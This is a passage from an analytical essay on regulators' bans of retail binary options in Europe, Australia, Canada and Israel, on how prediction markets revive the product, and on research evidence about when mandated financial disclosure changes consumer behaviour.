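The early improvement in Britain could have had other causes, because ESMA introduced several other measures on the same day as the warning. It capped leverage (the size of a trade relative to the customer's own money), banned bonuses, made firms close losing trades sooner, and stopped customers from losing more than they had deposited. The FCA (2019) later made all these measures, including the warning, permanent in Britain. Similar national rules remain in force across the EU, according to ESMA's *On identifying derivatives within the scope of the national product intervention measures* (2026).

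Leverage limits can reduce losses even if nobody reads the warnings. A customer with £1,000 can hold a position worth £500,000 at 500:1, but only £30,000 at 30:1. Fees grow with the size of the position, so smaller positions mean smaller losses. In an FCA example, a customer loses 1% of everything she trades. When her broker cuts the maximum leverage, her trading over the year falls from £500,000 to £250,000 and her loss falls from £5,000 to £2,500. Her account still loses money, so the FCA did not necessarily expect the limits to increase the share of profitable accounts.

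In January 2015, more than three years before the new warning, a UK firm chose to lower its leverage limits on a wide range of CFDs, which made it possible to measure the effect of leverage alone. The FCA compared the change in its customers' trading with the change at four firms that had kept their limits. Trading volume fell by about 28% relative to the other firms, and customers lost about the same percentage of what they traded. After the 2018 package, trading volume at UK firms fell by 41%, counting customers who had switched to professional status.

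If the 2015 result carries over, the leverage limits would explain about two thirds of the 2018 fall, leaving around 13 percentage points for the warning, the bonus ban and everything else. That is a loose estimate. The FCA thought limits imposed by a regulator might have a stronger effect than a firm's own decision, because traders might take them as a warning about the product. The 2015 cut also came six days after a sudden jump in the Swiss franc caused large losses, and the comparison removes the shock's effect only if it was the same for customers of all five firms.

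The FCA expected little from the warning. It estimated that the warning and the bonus ban together would save consumers £1.6 million a year, while the leverage limits would save them between £205 million and £351 million in trading losses. It therefore expected the two measures meant to help customers decide to save less than 1% as much as the one that changed the product. The £1.6 million figure is a 2016 forecast, so it does not prove that the warning had so little effect.

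In experiments, the warnings substantially improved understanding. In *The Effect of Risk Warning Content for Contract for Difference Products*, Mullett, Smart and Stewart (2018) showed British internet users a fictional CFD with either the old or the new style of warning. The new web page warning improved their answers on two of three measures. The FCA cites research in which the share of people who understood that they would probably lose money rose from 54% to 91.5% after they saw a standardized warning. But no study here isolates the warnings' effect on trading.

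### What disclosure did achieve

The best defense of disclosure is that it gave regulators evidence. They could justify banning binary options because they had firms' own data on how many customers lost money and how much they lost. Regulators got much of that data by requesting it from firms rather than from disclosures to customers, but published warnings have also provided evidence. The FCA took its 78% figure from the warnings of seven firms that held about 65% of the UK market.

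Spain's markets regulator, the CNMV, went further. In 2023 it used the loss percentages on firms' websites to argue that the existing rules had not protected the public. These figures are especially useful for monitoring firms licensed in other EU countries, which do not report regularly to the CNMV. The regulator then proposed to ban most CFD advertising to retail clients, along with call centers that promote CFDs and sales pay linked to customers' deposits or losses. Those measures target the sales pitch, which the warning had failed to outweigh.

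Lists of unlicensed firms can also protect people who never look at them. Banks can check payments against the lists before letting them through, and journalists can use the lists to decide which companies to investigate. Neither use depends on a customer's judgment during a sales call, which is where most warnings failed. It is unclear how many payments banks stopped by checking the lists.

Warnings are also cheap, and they leave customers free to choose. The FCA expected firms to spend very little on updating the loss percentages in theirs. Respondents to its 2016 proposals broadly supported the loss warning, but most opposed the leverage limits. Most of the consumers who replied did so with encouragement from CFD firms, so the responses may partly reflect which measure the firms expected to cost them money.

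One kind of binary option stayed legal, with disclosure as part of the protection. In September 2018, *European Securities and Markets Authority Decision (EU) 2018/1466* exempted contracts that lasted at least 90 days, came with a prospectus (a document on the product and its risks that a regulator has approved), and were sold by a provider that was fully hedged, so that it did not gain when customers lost. The German regulator had received no investor complaints about one such product, the inline warrant. The Authority did not think any one of these conditions would have been enough alone. A prospectus is more useful to buyers who have months to form a view and whose provider gains nothing from their losses.

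## What did the bans achieve, and what did they miss?

From 2016, one regulator after another stopped relying on warnings and closed the retail market instead. Belgium was the first in Europe. Its financial regulator, FSMA, had found sellers approaching pensioners, unemployed people and people already in financial difficulty, and from 18 August 2016 it banned the sale of binary options to consumers through electronic trading platforms. Israel had already made it illegal to sell them to Israelis, and in October 2017 its parliament voted 51 to 0 to make selling them to customers abroad a crime punishable by up to two years in prison (Ilan and Hirschauge, 2017, *Israeli Parliament Bans Booming Binary Options Industry*). Canada's provincial regulators, who work together as the Canadian Securities Administrators, followed in December 2017 everywhere except British Columbia (CSA, 2017).

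ESMA gained the power to restrict financial products in January 2018. That March it agreed to ban the sale of binary options to retail investors, and the ban took effect on 2 July. Each ban could last only three months, so ESMA renewed it three times. It let the ban lapse in July 2019, by which time most national regulators had permanent bans of their own. Britain's ban began in April 2019 and Australia's in May 2021. ASIC (2022) extended the Australian ban until October 2031.

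The bans differed in what they left out:

| Place | Took effect | What the ban left out |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | August 2016 | Contracts traded on an exchange or similar venue, professional investors, companies |
| Canada, except British Columbia | December 2017 | Contracts lasting 30 days or more |
| Israel | January 2018 | Unlicensed foreign exchange and CFD firms |
| EU | July 2018 | Professional clients and, from October 2018, some long-dated contracts |
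| UK | April 2019 | Professional clients |
| Australia | May 2021 | Wholesale clients (broadly, wealthy or professional investors), exchange-traded contracts |

### Why regulators rejected milder rules

ESMA argued that a milder rule would not be enough, because binary options combined bad odds, conflicts of interest, aggressive selling and opaque prices. A rule aimed at one of these faults would have left the others in place.

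ASIC made the most detailed comparison between a ban and other measures, because one respondent to its consultation proposed a complete alternative. Firms would assess each client's knowledge, publish the percentage of their clients who lost money, explain how they set prices, and stop offering bonuses. ASIC's *Regulation Impact Statement* (2021) estimated that these conditions would cost A$1.1 million a year, compared with A$67,000 for a ban, because a firm that stops selling a product has little left to comply with. ASIC expected the ban to save Australian customers at least A$6.7 million a year and the conditions to save them very little. It also feared that firms would advertise their loss percentages. A firm where 74% of clients lost money could present itself as a better choice than a rival where 80% did.

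ASIC estimated the effect of the conditions by judgment rather than measurement. It admitted that the effect of warnings on real investors' decisions is hard to isolate, and it relied on a review of disclosure in other financial products. Its point that the conditions would not have changed the odds is stronger.

A legal minimum payout would have improved customers' odds. If firms had been required to pay a 98% profit on winning even-odds contracts instead of 80%, the average loss would have dropped from 10% of the stake to 1%. A customer who made 150 trades would then have had a 47% chance of finishing ahead, up from 8%. But the seller's conflict of interest would have remained, and firms would have had more reason to cheat once they could no longer earn much from the odds. To catch cheating, a regulator would have had to check the prices behind millions of contracts that lasted a few minutes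 each.

Most of the Australian industry supported the ban, including four of the five licensed providers. Their support is weak evidence that the product was indefensible, because one of the four had already stopped selling binary options and the other three earned little from them. At one provider, binary options made up 0.002% of turnover. The provider with the largest market share sold nothing else, so the ban cost it far more than it cost the others.

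### The dispute over long-dated contracts

ESMA's ban exempted long-dated, fully hedged contracts with a prospectus, such as the inline warrant. An inline warrant is a binary option by any definition based on payoff, because it pays a fixed sum if a price stays within a set range until the contract expires and nothing if the price leaves that range.

A hedged provider buys positions that offset the contracts it sells. If a bank sells a warrant for €6.30 that could pay out €10, and spends €6 on matching protection, it keeps 30 cents whether or not the warrant pays out. In ESMA's standard example, an unhedged seller either gains €100 or pays out €80, so a tiny change in the 4pm price can be worth €180 to it. ESMA reasoned that hedged providers have no incentive to misreport prices or bet against their clients. It also noted that hedged providers tended to sell long-term contracts, while unhedged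 firms sold short-term ones.

The 90-day minimum limits how often a customer can trade. A customer who holds one such contract at a time can make about four trades a year. At a loss of 10% per trade, four trades cost 40% of one stake on average, while 150 short trades cost fifteen stakes. The protection is weakened because the 90 days run from the date of issue, so a customer can buy a contract shortly before it expires. ESMA also saw a risk that issuers would set the range close to the current price to encourage quick trading, and promised to watch for it.

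Two of ESMA's three conditions protect customers even if they read nothing. The hedging requirement keeps the seller from profiting when the customer loses, and the long minimum term slows down trading. Only the third condition, a prospectus, is disclosure, and a regulator has to approve it before anyone can sell the product.

The British regulator, the FCA, did not accept the exemption for listed contracts. When it consulted on its own ban, the German regulator, BaFin, replied that it had too little evidence of harm in its market to justify banning them. The French regulator, the AMF, had received few complaints about these contracts and took this as a sign that buyers understood the product. According to the AMF, established distributors sold them to a small and fairly stable group of clients, without aggressive marketing.

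The FCA conceded that long contracts might reduce compulsive gambling and that sellers might push them less aggressively. It banned them anyway, because buyers were still unlikely to profit over time and the fixed payment made a poor hedge. It also worried that firms would use an exemption to design products that avoided the ban.

ESMA and the FCA disagreed partly because they applied different tests. ESMA asked whether the product was likely to cause serious harm when sold under its three conditions, while the FCA asked whether the product's benefits outweighed its potential for harm. Few complaints are poor evidence on the FCA's question, since a customer who loses an honestly run bet at bad odds has nothing to complain about. They are better evidence on ESMA's question, because a customer with a grievance against a regulated German bank, unlike a victim of Yukom, knows whom to complain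 to. Neither side published figures on how much buyers of these contracts gained or lost, which would have done much to settle the matter. It was also easier for the FCA to be strict, because it believed that no British firm sold these contracts to the public, so its ban took nothing away from existing customers.

### What changed after the bans

ESMA (2020) reported that by early 2020 the EU no longer had an authorized retail market for binary options, and that national regulators had found few breaches. No new firm had received permission to sell binary options to the public.

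Australia has better data, because ASIC collected figures from five licensed firms for the 13 months before its ban and the eight months after it. Before the ban, between 74% and 77% of active retail clients lost money, and retail clients lost a net A$14 million, or about A$13 million a year. After the ban, retail clients at these firms lost nothing. The annual saving was roughly twice what ASIC forecast, mainly because the forecast rested on incomplete data.

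ASIC called the ban "fully effective" in preventing losses from trading binary options in Australia. But the absence of reported retail losses shows only that licensed firms obeyed the order, since a firm that has stopped selling to the public has no retail losses to report. The figure doesn't include losses by Australians who moved to unlicensed websites. The A$13 million is therefore the most the ban could have saved the licensed firms' customers each year, before subtracting what those customers went on to lose elsewhere.

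The ban did not cover wholesale clients, and 68% of them lost money in the months after it took effect, according to ASIC (2022). That is slightly lower than the share of retail clients who had lost money before the ban, but it covers a shorter period, and the share of losing accounts usually rises with time. Being wealthy or professional evidently gave wholesale clients little protection against losses.

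### Where the A$490 million went

The losses that the Australian ban prevented were a small fraction of the A$490 million that the licensed firms took in 2018, but the two figures cover very different groups of customers. The A$490 million was revenue from clients in Australia and abroad, most of them abroad. The firms had more than 280,000 retail clients in April 2019 but fewer than 12,000 by the time ASIC prepared its ban, and more than 95% of those remaining lived in Australia.

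ASIC caused this fall of about 96% two years before the ban. In April 2019 it warned licensed firms that serving customers in places with their own restrictions, such as Europe, Japan, North America and China, might break foreign laws. Some firms then stopped dealing with those customers. Japan's regulator had publicly named an Australian company, Highlow Markets, for operating there without registration in 2015, but foreign clients left in large numbers only after ASIC, which licensed the firms, intervened.

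This warning seems to have achieved more than any warning to customers. It went to a handful of companies that could lose their licenses, whereas hundreds of thousands of people would have had to read and act on a warning to customers. What happened to the foreign customers is unknown. Some probably stopped trading, and others may have moved to unlicensed sellers.

### What a ban can do about fraud

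ESMA's ban would not stop operators who invented trades and refused withdrawals, because fraud was already a crime everywhere in Europe. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism nonetheless titled its article on the decision *Binary options fraud finally banned*. British police told the Bureau that binary options were the biggest fraud affecting individuals in the country, but that they had no powers to deal with people based abroad.

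Canada shows most clearly what a ban could add, because no firm there had ever had permission to sell binary options to the public, so the ban removed no lawful retail trade. Several commenters on the draft told the CSA that fraudsters would ignore the ban, and two of them warned that it might interfere only with legal trading between institutions. The regulators expected the ban to let them tell the public that every offer was illegal, and to make it easier to stop payment processors and advertisers from helping the sellers.

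Banning the whole product is a sensible answer to warning lists that were always out of date, because a ban applies to a new brand on its first day. A customer doesn't need to check whether a broker is genuine, and a card company can refuse the entire category. Major card companies had already begun to restrict payments to unregistered sellers by the time Canada adopted its rule. The CSA said it had seen "positive outcomes" from the project but gave no figures for losses before and after. ASIC also hoped that publicity about its ban would put people off fraudulent offers. Australians who reported a binary options scam in 2017 had lost an average of A$43,000.

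Only Israel's law targeted the place where most of the callers worked. Israeli police had received 58 allegations of fraud and theft against binary options companies since 2009, and 20 had led to indictments. The law made the sale itself a crime, so prosecutors no longer had to prove that a particular company had cheated a particular customer in another country.

### How sellers and customers got around the bans

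Offshore websites were the simplest way around a ban. Under ESMA's reading of EU law, a firm outside the EU that has no authorization there may serve a European client only if the client makes contact entirely on their own initiative. Similarly, nobody breaks the Belgian ban if someone in Brussels searches for binary options and signs up with a site that does not advertise in Belgium or mention the country. The exception preserves the customer's freedom, but it also gives dishonest firms an easy defense, because a regulator must show who contacted whom first. ESMA knew by September 2018 that some foreign firms were actively approaching EU clients.

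In responses to ESMA's later review, which covered both binary options and CFDs, firms and trade bodies said some European companies had helped customers leave the EU market by setting up offshore departments or referring them to providers outside the EU. Before Australia's ban, three respondents told ASIC that Australians would move to unregulated sites. ASIC promised more warnings about unlicensed dealers but admitted that these might not work any better than the warnings on the product had.

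A customer could also stay with the same firm and ask to become a professional client, to whom the ban did not apply. Professional clients also gave up other protections meant for the public. Firms had an interest in suggesting the change, and ESMA's respondents reported that some promoted it to retail clients or approved requests too easily. The numbers were small for binary options, and national regulators saw only a slight rise in such clients in July 2018 compared with a year earlier. Canada closed this route by banning sales to all individuals, however wealthy, and to companies created only to trade binary options.

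Sellers could also change the product. The original draft of Israel's law would have covered unlicensed firms that sold CFDs and foreign exchange (forex) trading. Parliament narrowed it after the industry lobbied, and critics warned that fraudsters could carry on by slightly altering what they sold. Their concern was realistic, because a call center with trained staff, a script and a list of past victims could sell forex or cryptocurrency trading just as easily. The customer saw only a website and a balance that the operator controlled. The CSA had also anticipated a change, describing the fraudulent platforms as selling "primarily -- to date -- binary options". Nobody has counted how many operators switched, so the fall in binary options fraud doesn't show that this kind of fraud fell overall.

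Belgium made it harder for sellers who wanted to stay within the law to move the same sales operation to a similar product. Its ban on binary options also covered CFDs, leveraged forex and any derivative lasting less than an hour. It prohibited several sales methods too, including cold calls from outside call centers and fictitious bonuses.

### The American exception

In the United States, the public can still legally trade binary options, but generally only on a registered exchange. The rule depends on who is on the other side of the trade.

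The European contract costs €100 and pays €180 if an index rises, so the customer pays 55.6 cents for each euro of possible payout. The dealer charges another customer the same price to bet that the index will fall. Together the two customers pay €1.11 for a pair of contracts that is certain to pay €1. The dealer keeps the remaining 11 cents, which is the source of the 10% average loss.

On an exchange, the two customers trade with each other. If they both think the odds are even, one pays 50 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the index rises, and the other pays 50 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it doesn't. The exchange holds the dollar and gives it to the winner. If it charges each customer one cent, together they pay $1.02 and receive $1, an average loss of about 2%. The exchange earns its fee whoever wins, so it has no reason to delay the expiry or alter the final price. In this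 respect it is like the hedged provider in ESMA's exemption.

Regulators disagreed about how much exchange trading protected customers. The FSMA left exchange-traded contracts out of its ban because it considered having many participants and a settlement system to be safeguards in themselves. ESMA's ban applied whether or not a contract traded on an exchange. Several commenters on the Canadian draft asked for an exception like the American one, and one argued that legal contracts would draw customers away from illegal sellers, but the CSA refused. American experience gives that argument little support, because the legal exchanges did not prevent large frauds such as BeeOptions.

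Trading on an exchange also doesn't make the customer a better forecaster. Another trader still wins what the customer loses, and that trader may know more. If a contract costs 50 cents but has a 40% chance of paying $1, the buyer loses 20% on average, twice as much as with the dealer, even though the exchange is honest.

### Prediction markets

Binary options have returned on a much larger scale as event contracts. A buyer on a prediction market might pay 60 cents for a contract that pays $1 if a candidate wins an election and nothing otherwise. That is a binary option with a payout rate of 40/60, or 67%, and the buyer has to be right 60% of the time to break even before fees. The price in cents is always the break-even percentage before fees, so the odds are much easier to see than on a dealer's website.

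Seeing the odds does not stop people from misjudging them. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2025), in *Makers and Takers*, studied prices on Kalshi, a CFTC-regulated exchange for event contracts. Cheap contracts won less often than their prices implied. People who bought contracts for under 10 cents lost most of their money on average, while buyers of expensive contracts made a small profit on average. Traders who accepted an existing offer also did worse than those who posted offers and waited. These averages per contract do not measure the share of accounts that lost money, the figure European regulators relied on for binary options, but they do show that customers can get very poor returns even when no dealer sets the odds.

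Insiders add to the problem, because a few people know the results of some events in advance. A campaign worker, for example, may know that a candidate is about to withdraw. *ESMA Finds Prediction Markets Rife With Inside Trading and Unauthorised in EU* (Tupikova, 2026) reports the findings of a study of prediction markets in ESMA's *TRV Risk Monitor* (2026). Short-term bets on a share index don't have this problem, because nobody knows in advance where the index will be in six minutes.

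In American courts, the dispute has been mainly about which government has authority. A federal judge in Washington ruled in September 2024 that the CFTC had wrongly blocked Kalshi's contracts on which party would control Congress. When several states tried to apply their gambling laws to the exchange's sports contracts, Kalshi argued that federal regulation overrode them. In April 2025, federal judges in Nevada and New Jersey temporarily protected the exchange from state action. A Maryland judge refused to do so that August, and the Nevada judge lifted his order in November. None of these rulings depended on whether customers were likely to lose money, the question that decided the matter for binary options in Europe.

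European authorities have gone the other way. In June 2026, nine gambling regulators jointly warned of the dangers of prediction markets during the football World Cup (Mamudi, 2026, *European gambling regulators warn of prediction market risks*). ESMA issued a reminder in July that some event contracts fall under the binary options rules. *ESMA confirms some prediction markets contracts fall under European financial regulation* (Goldsmith, 2026) described this as part of a wider tightening of scrutiny. The rules apply most clearly to a contract on a share index, because it pays a fixed sum in cash or nothing. A contract on a football match looks more like a bet. Financial and gambling regulators have supported each other. *How Europe is calling time on prediction markets' regulatory free ride* (Bjoerck, 2026) reported that ESMA's position helped gambling authorities that were already fighting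 these platforms.

The bans are still weak against unlicensed companies, and the largest prediction platforms hold no EU authorization, as Tupikova noted. ESMA can state that the rules prohibit a sale, but national regulators have to enforce them against companies they have never licensed. *European regulators warn about prediction markets, showing divergence from the US* (Gonzalez and Hodge, 2026) attributes the reluctance of the EU and UK to embrace these markets partly to the difficulty of supervising them.

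Issuers have also begun to repackage prediction market contracts. *Issuers wrap prediction market bets for European clients* (Siponmaa and Bartholomew, September 2026) reported that Marex and Otala were offering structured notes, debt securities whose repayment depends on something else, to European firms that could not trade the contracts directly. The retail bans do not prevent sales to professional investors. In countries that kept ESMA's exemption, an issuer could in principle also offer the public a note that paid a fixed sum or nothing, if the note met the exemption's three conditions. The FCA's stricter ban would still prevent its sale to British retail investors.

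## When does disclosure change what people do?

Regulators concluded from the binary options market that giving customers more information would not protect them. Researchers have tested disclosure in lending, insurance, investment and food, usually by showing information to some people and not to others and comparing what they did next. *Disclosure* (2019), a joint report by the Australian regulator ASIC and its Dutch counterpart, the AFM, collects a decade of such evidence from four countries. The regulators called disclosure necessary but often insufficient, and sometimes harmful. ASIC announced that it was time to stop relying on disclosure as the default way to protect consumers. But the two regulators chose their cases to illustrate the limits of disclosure, so the collection can't show how often disclosure fails. It succeeded in some studies from other sources.

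### A warning that most of the country could recite

Since April 2009, Dutch adverts for consumer credit have had to carry the warning "Caution! Borrowing money costs money". Members of parliament had wanted to ban credit adverts on television because problem debt was rising. A government study found no proof that the adverts caused the rise, so ministers required a warning instead. The financial regulator, the AFM, chose the wording that consumers expected to work best. Within six months more than 80% of the population could recite it, and the AFM declared the warning a success.

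The first test of the warning's effect on behavior came seven years later, in AFM's *Caution! Borrowing money costs money* (2016). For two months, a Dutch bank randomly showed visitors to its website the official warning, an alternative version or no warning, which produced more than 60,000 observations. The warnings made no difference to how often people clicked on adverts, how much they asked to borrow or whether they took out a loan. Of 13 measures of how people used the site, 12 showed no difference. The exception was that people who saw no warning were more likely to open a form for changing an existing loan. The AFM gave this little weight, because a few of so many comparisons will look significant by chance.

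Most visitors in the trial already knew the official sentence, so the group that did not see it was still largely informed, although the unfamiliar alternatives failed too. The trial also lasted only two months, which was too short to detect a slow change in attitudes to debt.

AFM (2021) could also have missed a modest effect. It gave figures for one comparison between two groups of about 5,900 visitors each, in which 2.8% of one group and 2.6% of the other applied for a loan. With so few applications, chance could easily produce a gap of 0.6 percentage points, about a fifth of the application rate. The comparison would therefore probably not have detected a warning that cut applications by a tenth.

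### Warnings that people misunderstood

In Australia, "general advice" is financial advice that does not take the client's circumstances into account. Firms must warn clients of this because general advice gives them much weaker legal protection than personal advice. ASIC found that only 41% of the people it studied understood the limits of general advice despite the warning, and that 38% wrongly thought the adviser had to consider their finances. Some saw the warning as a way for firms to "cover themselves", while others trusted the adviser to mention anything important. The warning may have helped a few people, but the 41% doesn't show how many because it includes anyone who already understood.

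Warnings can also stop people from finding out more. British rules require every financial advert, even a tweet, to give a balanced picture on its own. *Blackbird's alarm call or nightingale's lullaby* (Mullett, Smart and Stewart, 2018) reports ten online experiments with tweets for fictional financial products, each linked to a web page with more detail. Warnings in the tweets made people like the products less and made them less likely to open the pages. In the last two experiments, participants were given a financial need that only one type of product would meet, and they were 7% to 14% less likely to choose the right one when the tweets carried warnings. The researchers' main explanation is that people put off by the warnings never reached the details that would have helped them choose. Clearer wording on the web page improved understanding, but adding the label "FCA warning" to the tweets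 reduced it.

A warning about binary options should put people off. Deterrence becomes harmful when suitable and unsuitable products carry similar warnings, because people may avoid both. Stronger warnings on only the riskiest products can avoid this problem but create another.

Delias, Farghly and colleagues (2022), in *Going beyond 'capital at risk'*, showed 14,250 people adverts for ordinary shares and for a high-risk investment, either crowdfunding or cryptoassets. On the high-risk advert, some people saw the usual "Your capital is at risk", while others saw more specific warnings in large type on a red background, such as "Don't invest unless you're prepared to lose all your money". The specific warnings improved understanding and made people less likely to recommend the investment to a hypothetical friend. They also made ordinary shares, which still carried the usual warning, seem less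 risky. Nobody was investing their own money, so the experiment measured beliefs and intentions rather than behavior.

Britain is still working out how to warn people about ordinary investments. In April 2026 the Investment Association, which represents fund managers, published a review of these warnings with support from the FCA and the Treasury. The FCA's *Risk warnings for mainstream investments* describes what firms misunderstand about risk warnings.

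Official approval can also mislead investors. When the AFM approves a prospectus, it checks that the document is complete, consistent and clear, but not that it is true. In 2016, 43% of Dutch retail investors thought approval meant the information was correct, up from a third in 2012, and 15% thought the AFM had approved the investment itself.

### When advisers admit a conflict of interest

Experiments by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore cast doubt on the idea that binary options customers would have been safer if salespeople had admitted their conflict of interest. In their best-known study, volunteers guessed the value of a jar of coins that they could see only briefly from a distance, with help from advisers who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. When the volunteers learned about this incentive, they trusted the advice less, but the advisers also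 exaggerated more. The volunteers did not lower their guesses enough to compensate, so disclosure left them worse off.

The researchers think advisers who have disclosed a bias feel free to act on it. ASIC and AFM add that disclosure can also make some clients trust an adviser more for being candid. It can make others suspicious, but they follow the advice anyway because refusing would show their distrust.

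The coin experiment involved strangers and small sums, so the effect could be smaller for advisers who have a reputation to protect. A call center worker using a false name has no such reputation, and the pressure to follow the advice is probably stronger in a long phone call than in a laboratory.

### The payday loan experiment

The clearest evidence that information can change financial behavior comes from payday lending. A payday loan is a small cash loan due on the borrower's next payday, usually with a fee of $15 to $17 for every $100 borrowed. The fee looks modest, but many borrowers renew the loan several times and pay the fee again each time.

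Bertrand and Morse (2009), in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, persuaded a large American lender to change the envelopes in which it handed over the cash. In 77 stores in 2008, they randomly assigned each store a message for each day, or the ordinary envelope for comparison. The lender then gave them the records of 1,441 borrowers for about four months afterward. All three messages reduced the average amount that people borrowed in each pay period:

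| Message on the envelope | What it showed | Fall in amount borrowed |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in dollars | Fees on a $300 loan, rising from $45 for two weeks to $270 for three months, against $2.50 to $15 on a credit card | $55 (23%) |
| Annual interest rate | 443%, against 16% for a credit card and 18% for a car loan | $38 (16%) |
| Time to repay | How many times people typically renew a loan before they repay it | $28 (12%) |

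The dollar message also made people less likely to borrow at all. Borrowers with ordinary envelopes took out a loan in 54% of the pay periods that followed, and the dollar message lowered this by 5.9 percentage points, or 11%. The other two messages had smaller and less certain effects on this measure. A savings planner included in some envelopes had no effect.

The dollar message probably worked best because it added up the fees, which borrowers were not doing for themselves. When the researchers later phoned some of them and asked what it would cost to borrow $300 for three months, the most common answer was the fee for a single pay period. Buyers of binary options had the same difficulty with repeated trades.

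The dollar message had the least effect on borrowers with college degrees. ASIC and AFM describe a similar pattern in an American experiment on adverts for investment funds. A strong warning that high returns tend not to last lowered expectations among people who knew little about investing, but not among those who knew a lot. Warnings seem to work best on people who have not yet formed a view of the product. That is discouraging for binary options, because many customers had already heard a salesperson's view.

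The payday result is encouraging but not very precise. The margin of error on the 11% figure runs from about 3% to 19%, and only about a fifth of invited borrowers agreed to take part. Some participants may have taken loans from other lenders, which would not appear in the records. The effect was just as large at stores with no competitor nearby, but only 66 borrowers used those stores.

Credit Slips' *Disclosure 2.5* (2013), a blog post, praises the study but raises a more serious objection, that the lender did nothing in response to the disclosures. A lender that had to hand out such envelopes permanently could train its staff to distract customers from the message or redesign its fees. Bertrand and Morse expected a permanent rule to have one advantage, that customers would see the message on every visit. They took no position on whether disclosure was enough. The borrowers who did not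 change their behavior may have misjudged the cost, or they may have had good reasons to pay it.

### When sellers respond to the information

Disclosure can also help people who never read it, if it makes sellers improve what they sell. The classic example is Los Angeles County, which in 1998 began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade for hygiene in the window. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers favored restaurants with better grades, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20%. For years these findings were one of the best arguments for simple, compulsory labels.

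The evidence that restaurant hygiene grades improved health did not hold up. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) pointed out in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before the grades appeared, so hospital admissions would have fallen anyway as the outbreak passed. Admissions fell in the same way in neighboring counties that had not changed their grading. The rise in hygiene scores is also ambiguous, because an inspector who knows that deducting one point would take away a restaurant's A may decide not to deduct it.

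The evidence on food labels is broader. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019) combined 60 studies and found that labels reduced the calories people consumed by about 7%. Labels also led manufacturers to cut salt by about 9% and artificial trans fat by about 64%, although the trans fat figure comes from only three studies. This fits a 2014 review by Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman, which AFM cites for the finding that disclosure often affects firms more than consumers.

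A food company can remove trans fat from its biscuits and still sell them, but a binary options firm had much less room to improve its product because its profit came from its customers' losses.

### A warning and a fee limit in the same market

The American CARD Act of 2009 allows a direct comparison between disclosure and price limits because it applied both to credit cards. It restricted fees such as those for paying late or exceeding a credit limit. It also required monthly statements to show the monthly payment that would clear the balance in three years, and how much interest this would save compared with paying only the minimum.

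*Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, 2015) used data on 160 million card accounts to compare consumer cards with small-business cards, which the law did not cover. It estimated that the fee limits reduced the cost of borrowing by 1.6% of the average balance a year, and by more than 5.3% for customers with low credit scores, for a total saving of $11.9 billion a year. It found no sign that banks had raised interest rates or lent less to make up for it. After the new statements appeared, slightly more customers paid the three-year amount, but the study detected no change in how much customers paid overall.

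The FCA forecast a similar contrast between CFD warnings and leverage limits, but the credit card figures are stronger evidence because they measure what happened. They do not show that a fee limit always works better than disclosure, since the limits applied to fees that were easy to define and that many customers did not expect to pay.

Part of the problem may have been the three-year figure. People tend to treat a number on a bill as a suggestion, an effect psychologists call anchoring. ASIC and AFM describe an earlier study of American card data by Wang and Keys, in which the effect on payments depended on the exact combination of messages. One combination raised them by $24 a month and another by only $4. When the three-year figure appeared without a strong warning about minimum payments, some customers who had been paying in full began to pay less. In a hypothetical online test, British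 researchers found that removing the minimum payment from the screen raised repayments by nearly 20%.

### Four conditions for success

Together, these studies suggest that disclosure is most likely to change behavior when the information is short and easy to compare, people get it when they can act on it, they have an alternative, and the seller can't easily counteract the disclosure. No study has varied these conditions one at a time. They are inferred from experiments that differed in many other ways, and the evidence is stronger for some conditions than for others.

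There is fairly good evidence that short, comparable information helps people choose, but shortening a document isn't enough. The AFM asked 384 Dutch investors to choose between three bonds, one of which was better than the others in every way that mattered. Among those who read a three-page standard document, 34% put all their money in the best bond, compared with 24% of those who read a four-page summary of the prospectus. In a similar Australian test with home insurance, 41% of people chose the best policy after reading a two-page fact sheet, no better than those who read the full document. Other research found that people judge deals badly when they have to weigh more than two or three features. The payday message avoided this problem by reducing the comparison to one sum of money.

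Timing matters, though earlier is not always better. Warnings in tweets came before people had seen the details and discouraged them from looking. Many Australian insurance buyers received the documents only after they had agreed to buy. The payday envelope also came after the customer had taken out a loan, but it could still inform the decision whether to renew. A binary options customer who traded every few minutes had many such decisions to make, but very little time to think about each one.

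The evidence for the third condition, having an alternative, comes mainly from interviews. Australian payday lenders have to display a warning that mentions cheaper sources of help. Researchers working for ASIC interviewed 30 people, 20 of whom had taken out such loans, and found that the borrowers largely understood the cost but borrowed anyway because they needed the money at once. One said that without the loan they would be homeless. American payday borrowers also had few other sources of credit, yet some cut back, so borrowing less can itself be an alternative. Binary options customers easily met this condition because they could keep their money.

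The last condition matters most for binary options, because the seller had so much influence over the customer. Australia's Consumer Action Law Centre found that payday lenders put the compulsory warning at the bottom of the web page, covered part of it with another message, or showed it only after the customer had entered their contact details.

### Should lawmakers give up on mandated disclosure?

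The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think that lawmakers should stop relying on disclosure rather than try to improve it. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), they argue that shortening a document does not make a complicated choice simple. A short document may omit the fact that a particular customer needs, and hardly anyone can use one that includes everything. Even a perfect document is one of many that a person receives, and nobody has time to read them all. They also think that lawmakers choose disclosure because it is cheap and looks like action, which can delay rules that would work better.

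The Australian insurance test supports the claim that disclosure can't be made to work, since the short document helped no more than the long one. The payday experiment is evidence against it, because one printed comparison reduced borrowing for months at almost no cost. The 11% reduction is small if most payday borrowing is a mistake, but a ban would also have stopped people for whom the loan was sensible.

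Defenders of disclosure reply that it should not be judged only by what individual customers do. Journalists can use the information to expose bad deals, and competitors can use it to advertise better ones. ASIC and AFM, despite their criticisms, accept that regulators use disclosure to keep markets honest and that customers can rely on it later in a dispute. Disclosure rules also make it easier to prosecute a firm that lied about a required fact or left it out. The SEC's complaint against Spot Option relied partly on such omissions.

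This defense works better for public reporting than for warnings to customers. Journalists and competitors need accurate figures published in a standard form, whether or not customers notice a warning on the screen. The CFD loss percentages were useful to Spain's regulator in this way. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objections therefore count much more against notices that ordinary people have to read than against public reporting.

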